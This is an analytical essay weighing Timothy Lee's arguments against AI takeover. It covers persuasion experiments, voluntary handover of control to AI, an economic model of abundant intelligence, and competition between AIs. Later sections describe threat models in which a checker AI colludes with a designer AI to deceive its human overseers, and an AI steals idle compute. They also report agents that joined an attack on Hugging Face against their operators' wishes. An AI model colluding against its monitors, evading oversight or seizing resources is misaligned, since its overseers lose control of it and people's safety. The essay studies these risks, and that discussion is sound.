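Lee doubts that an AI could have a "persuasiveness superpower". In a comment at Understanding AI that is apparently his, he argues that people listen to those they trust, and that talking in person is more persuasive than a phone call, which is more persuasive than text. An AI starts with no friends and can't meet anyone in person.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) have since tested part of this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They ran three experiments in which 76,977 people in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. With everything tuned for persuasion, a conversation moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Tailoring the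 arguments to the individual helped very little. The models were most persuasive when they included many factual claims, and the most persuasive versions also got more facts wrong.

Voters' choice of candidate seems harder to shift. Before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland found shifts of around 10 points.

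So a stranger that communicates only in text can change people's minds, which counts against Lee's account of how persuasion works. But the participants had agreed to take part and had no reason to end the conversation early. Shifting someone's opinion of a tax policy by a few points is also very different from persuading them to commit a crime.

But average effects may be the wrong measure, because the plot Lee describes needs only thousands of helpers. If an AI approached a billion people and one in 100,000 agreed, it would have 10,000. Many of them would be no use, and some of the people who refused would go to the police, which is Lee's point about suspicious workers. None of these experiments measured how many people would help, or how many would report the request.

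There is also evidence that people become attached to chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot most were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so the loneliness may have come first. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users protested that it brought the model back for paying customers within days. An AI released today might therefore start with some human supporters. But users' loyalty gave GPT-4o only limited power, since OpenAI still retired it from ChatGPT the following February.

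### Handing over control willingly

People gave the presidents in Lee's picture the job without being overpowered, and they could give power to machines in the same way, without any plot. Lee didn't discuss this possibility in 2014. Grace raised one version of it, in which AIs persuade people that AIs are an oppressed minority and deserve more power.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power without any AI seeking it or deceiving anyone. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, companies and governments have less reason to serve them. A company that kept people in charge would lose business to faster rivals, and people with less money would have less influence over the laws that might protect them. If this is right, the machines' dependence on people that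 reassured Lee is also part of what gives ordinary people power, and each successful use of automation removes some of that power. The argument is less convincing about how far the process would go, because people who lose their jobs can still vote to limit it.

By November 2026 the leaders of AI companies were arguing in public about whether people should hand authority to superintelligent systems. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely do so. Mills also cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including that people would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI. Supporters of the idea compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that once the cars are safer than human drivers, insisting on driving leads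 to avoidable deaths. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both spoke in favor of human control. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said society should never give up self-determination for efficiency, and he distinguished an AI governing society from one completing a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they were building. Axios stood by its report. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements make it reasonable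 to infer that he supports a handover.

Amodei's distinction is clear enough for driving a car, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can lose control one task at a time. An official who approves every recommendation from a system that nobody else understands is still formally in charge. So the distinction protects people only if they can tell when a series of tasks has turned into governing, and can still take the work back.

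Many people in the industry seem to think a handover of control to AI is coming whether they like it or not. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a big AI company who didn't want a benevolent AI to rule people but saw no other outcome after superintelligence. Dean Ball of OpenAI calls this a "silent consensus" and says people share it because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). OpenAI now proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks the companies have no workable alternative to a handover, and the only better plan he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

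In the comments at Understanding AI, Lee agreed that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He recommended not putting AI in charge of weapons and other key infrastructure, which he thought was a better response than trying to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AI.

One reader objected that the advice would mean giving up much of what AI and robots could do in the physical world. The reader compared Lee to someone who says there is no monster under the bed but wants to burn the bed just in case, and thought alignment would require giving up less if researchers could make it work. Lee can hardly count on alignment working, given what he conceded about it in his 2025 review.

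People would give up little by keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, but a great deal by keeping it out of lorries, warehouses and power grids, and anyone who ignored the rule would gain an advantage. The same temptation exists with weapons. Mills reports that Amodei said in February 2026 that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. Lee acknowledged that people might not have the foresight and discipline to follow his advice.

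## Does intelligence lose its value when there is plenty of it?

Lee's fifth reason is that intelligence would lose value as it spread. Electronic Design quotes his conclusion that the most valuable resources would be "those that are naturally limited, like land, energy, and minerals." He seems to have meant that a clever machine would be one of very many, and that someone else would own the resources it needed.

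### A model of cheap intelligence

Let Y be everything an economy produces, I the total supply of intelligence, human and artificial, and R the supply of natural resources. Suppose that

Y = I^0.7 × R^0.3

The exponents are only for illustration. In a competitive market, the price of each input equals its marginal value, the amount one more unit adds to output. This is 0.7Y/I for intelligence and 0.3Y/R for resources.

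Now suppose that people supply 1 unit of intelligence, machines add another 99, and R stays fixed at 1. Output rises about 25-fold, because 100^0.7 is about 25. So far Lee is right, because the price of a unit of intelligence falls to a quarter of what it was, and the price of resources rises 25-fold.

But in this model, the suppliers of intelligence always receive 70% of output, however much intelligence there is. Before the machines arrived, that whole share went to people. Afterwards, people supply 1% of the intelligence and receive 0.7% of output, so a worker's pay has dropped by three quarters even though the economy is 25 times as rich. The machines' owners receive about 69% of output, which is 17 times the old economy's total output.

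So low marginal value doesn't by itself make superintelligence safe. One more glass of water is worth almost nothing to a city, but anyone who could shut off the whole supply could demand a great deal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), lists both takeover by AI and takeover by the people who control superintelligence as dangers.

Lee's argument is stronger against a single rogue machine that starts with nothing. A reader of his 2023 post at Understanding AI applied the argument to a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million. The reader thought that businesses using similar AIs would already have taken the easy opportunities. This seems right, but such competition only makes honest trade less profitable. If land and energy become 25 times as valuable, a machine with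 almost any goal also has more reason to take them, including the land people live on.

### What the model assumes

The result depends on how easily intelligence can replace resources. If the formula is instead Y = 1/(0.7/I + 0.3/R), the two substitute for each other less easily, and the same 100-fold increase in intelligence raises output only about threefold. Intelligence's share of income falls from 70% to about 2%, and the price of a unit of intelligence falls to roughly a thousandth of what it was. As in the world Lee described, the owners of land and minerals get nearly everything, which is much worse for anyone who works for a living. If machines can instead find ways to do without scarce materials, intelligence might earn more than 70% of income.

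R may not stay fixed either. Better mining and cheaper solar panels would raise the usable supply, and MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss who should get resources from space. But raising the supply would take time, and Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, argues that a million times as many agents writing software would soon run short of hardware and energy.

Pascual Restrepo's economics paper *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models a world in which computers can do all economically valuable work. In the model, wages end up at the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows. Wages can still be high, since plumbers will be well paid if the computing power needed to copy their work is expensive. The scarce resource in the model is computing power, which is not on Lee's list, though making and running computers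 takes minerals and energy.

People could live well in such an economy if they owned enough of it or could tax it. Norway shares its oil income widely, but many oil states don't, partly because a government funded by oil depends less on its citizens' work. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the comparison to AI. They want developers to favour AI that helps workers over AI that replaces them, and they want democratic institutions strengthened before people lose their bargaining power.

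For the question of a takeover, the least realistic assumption is that intelligence comes in interchangeable units. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in 2008 blog posts that became the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson said the simplest economic models should combine the number of workers, their hours, their speed and their training into one quantity of labour. Yudkowsky answered that nine women can't have a baby in one month, and that four chimpanzees don't add up to a human even though a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. If he is right, ordinary intelligence could be nearly free and the best mind in the world could still have an enormous advantage.

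### Prices, electricity and pay so far

Lee was right about the price. In Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, Cottier and colleagues (2025) found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions had fallen about 40-fold a year. For other levels of ability, the annual fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. These figures are for matching a fixed level of ability, though, and people pay more for the newest models because those models can do things the cheaper ones can't.

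The new abundance may be easiest to see in software. Kirgis (2026) writes in *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI* that anyone who can describe a digital product can now get AI to build it. Kirgis thinks the only obstacles left are motivation and will, and then adds the physical world, where Lee expected the scarcity to be.

Electricity use is rising. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would double their consumption to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 (an average of about 114 gigawatts), with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. But the agency lists slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as the constraints on growth. These are physical limits, as Lee predicted, but people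 can build more factories and power lines, so the limits aren't fixed by nature as land is.

A reader of Lee's 2025 review at Understanding AI asked whether a hostile superintelligence could manage with existing power supplies, or would have to spend a decade getting permission for another 100 gigawatts. Someone replied that it could steal idle capacity from ordinary computers, as criminals already do. Another reader objected that people would investigate when their machines ran hot and the fans sped up. That is a good objection if the AI needs a huge amount of stolen computing, but it doesn't apply to an AI doing its assigned work in a data centre, where everyone expects the machines to be busy.

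There is also some sign of the shift in income. The International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (2026) that employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That put the year on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But the share had been falling for decades before chatbots existed, and it falls whenever profits grow faster than pay, so it would be a mistake to attribute the drop to AI replacing workers.

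### The best AI against the second-best

Lee has since used abundance to make a different argument, about rivalry between AIs. In his 2023 post he predicted that AI would produce "a pluralistic and competitive economy" instead of one system that rules the world. His 2025 review at Understanding AI illustrates the idea with chess. Someone losing to a chess program can run another copy of it, play whatever it recommends, and win about half the time. He thinks the first superhuman AI will probably be only slightly smarter than the smartest people, and that rival companies will match it within a few months. He therefore asks whether the best AI could outwit people advised by the second-best.

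This is better than his original argument because it deals with differences in quality. It doesn't matter that a superintelligence can outthink any person if people have something nearly as clever working for them. But the argument depends on the leading AI's advantage staying small, and Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated years earlier whether it would.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which improves its own tools in secret until it can undercut nearly every industry. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart saw before almost anyone how computers could help people build better computers, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that building useful tools takes thousands of small insights from a large community, so a small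 group with a few big insights can't get far.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had improved too little of what the team did. If a tool accounts for 5% of a group's performance, making it 50% better raises performance by only 2.5%, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If it accounts for half, the gain is 25%. Engelbart could make it easier to copy and paste but couldn't improve the brains that came up with the ideas, whereas an AI that redesigned its own thinking could improve the source of its ideas.

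Speed might also turn a small lead into a large one. Yudkowsky considered software minds that ran a thousand times as fast as people. A one-day lead would then give a project about 2.7 years of extra thinking time, as long as the work needed no slow experiments or outside parts.

Hanson listed things that keep the leader from getting far ahead of the rest: many competitors, leaks, shared standards, and firms' need for inputs from each other, which gives the winner's suppliers a share of its gains. He pointed out that Britain began the Industrial Revolution without taking over the world. Yudkowsky accepted the list but doubted that AIs with different designs could easily share what they had learned. Hanson expected commercial pressure to produce common standards, as it had for cars.

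Up to late 2026 the race looked more like Hanson's picture. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. On 17 November the testing firm Artificial Analysis placed OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra just behind it, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026), and the best Chinese models with downloadable weights were some months behind. These comparisons leave out models companies keep to themselves, such as those Alpöge used on the Riemann hypothesis. They also can't settle the argument, because a close race is compatible with Yudkowsky's view until AIs do most of the work of improving themselves, which is when he expected the leader to pull away.

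Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would pass quickly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein has held up less well. Jeffrey Ladish, who shares much of his worry, thinks he was quite wrong about this. Ladish's comment appears in Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Mowshowitz agrees that the time in between is a real source of hope, though he expects it to last years, not decades. During that time, people could use fairly clever AIs to study and contain cleverer ones.

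### Would the rivals help?

Mowshowitz's roundup also comes closest to a published reply to Lee's review by name. Mowshowitz calls Lee a sceptic of the book's central arguments and reports that he found the book surprisingly well written, but doesn't answer his point about rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares had already addressed the general idea in the book. In a passage Harms quotes in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, they say they could have told their story with thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting until a change of strategy would bring military success. They call it a hard question whether a single AI will come out on top, and don't claim that one will.

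In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) had already explained why he expected AIs to side with each other. Suppose people ask one AI to design a molecular machine and a second to check the design for traps. The designer's secret goal is to make staples, and the checker's is to make paper clips. The designer could commit to sharing the universe equally with any checker that lets the design through. If the checker can read the designer's code and confirm that the commitment is real, both do better by cheating the people. People can't join the bargain because they can't read the code well enough to know which promises are binding. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes the fullest version of such a deal, in which the AIs adopt a single shared set of goals that gives each as much control over the future as it could expect to win by fighting.

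Someone once raised the example of lawyers with Yudkowsky. Prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other far more often than with any one client, yet the courts still mostly work. The example shows that a common language isn't enough to make opponents conspire. It is less reassuring about machines, because lawyers live in the society they would be cheating and mostly share its values.

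Another of Lee's readers, commenting on his 2025 review, thought competition would keep AIs honest. An AI that pursued its own ends would risk losing its work to a rival, and other AIs could help people catch it. Firms deal with dishonest employees this way, and it should work against a misbehaving AI that acts alone. But leading companies train their models in similar ways on much of the same text, so a flaw in one may turn up in the others. An AI with the same flaw as the one it is checking may not notice anything wrong, even if the two never communicate.

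METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated with each other in July 2026, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This shows that AIs can work together against their operators' wishes without anything like the code-reading that Yudkowsky described. But these agents all came from one company, and they seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored. The incident doesn't show that AIs from competing companies would cooperate, or that any of these agents wanted power.

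Even loyal rival AIs might not be able to stop a hostile one. Mowshowitz passes on Harms's point that several equally powerful AIs may make things more dangerous, because companies in a close race have less time to spend on safety. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that good AIs could often fail to stop a bad one because attacking may be easier than defending, people may not trust the good AIs with enough power, and resources are limited. Lee's own argument about experiments adds to the problem. If a hostile AI released an engineered virus, the second-best AI might design a vaccine within hours, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to everyone. The attacker could have done its slow work before anyone knew about the threat.
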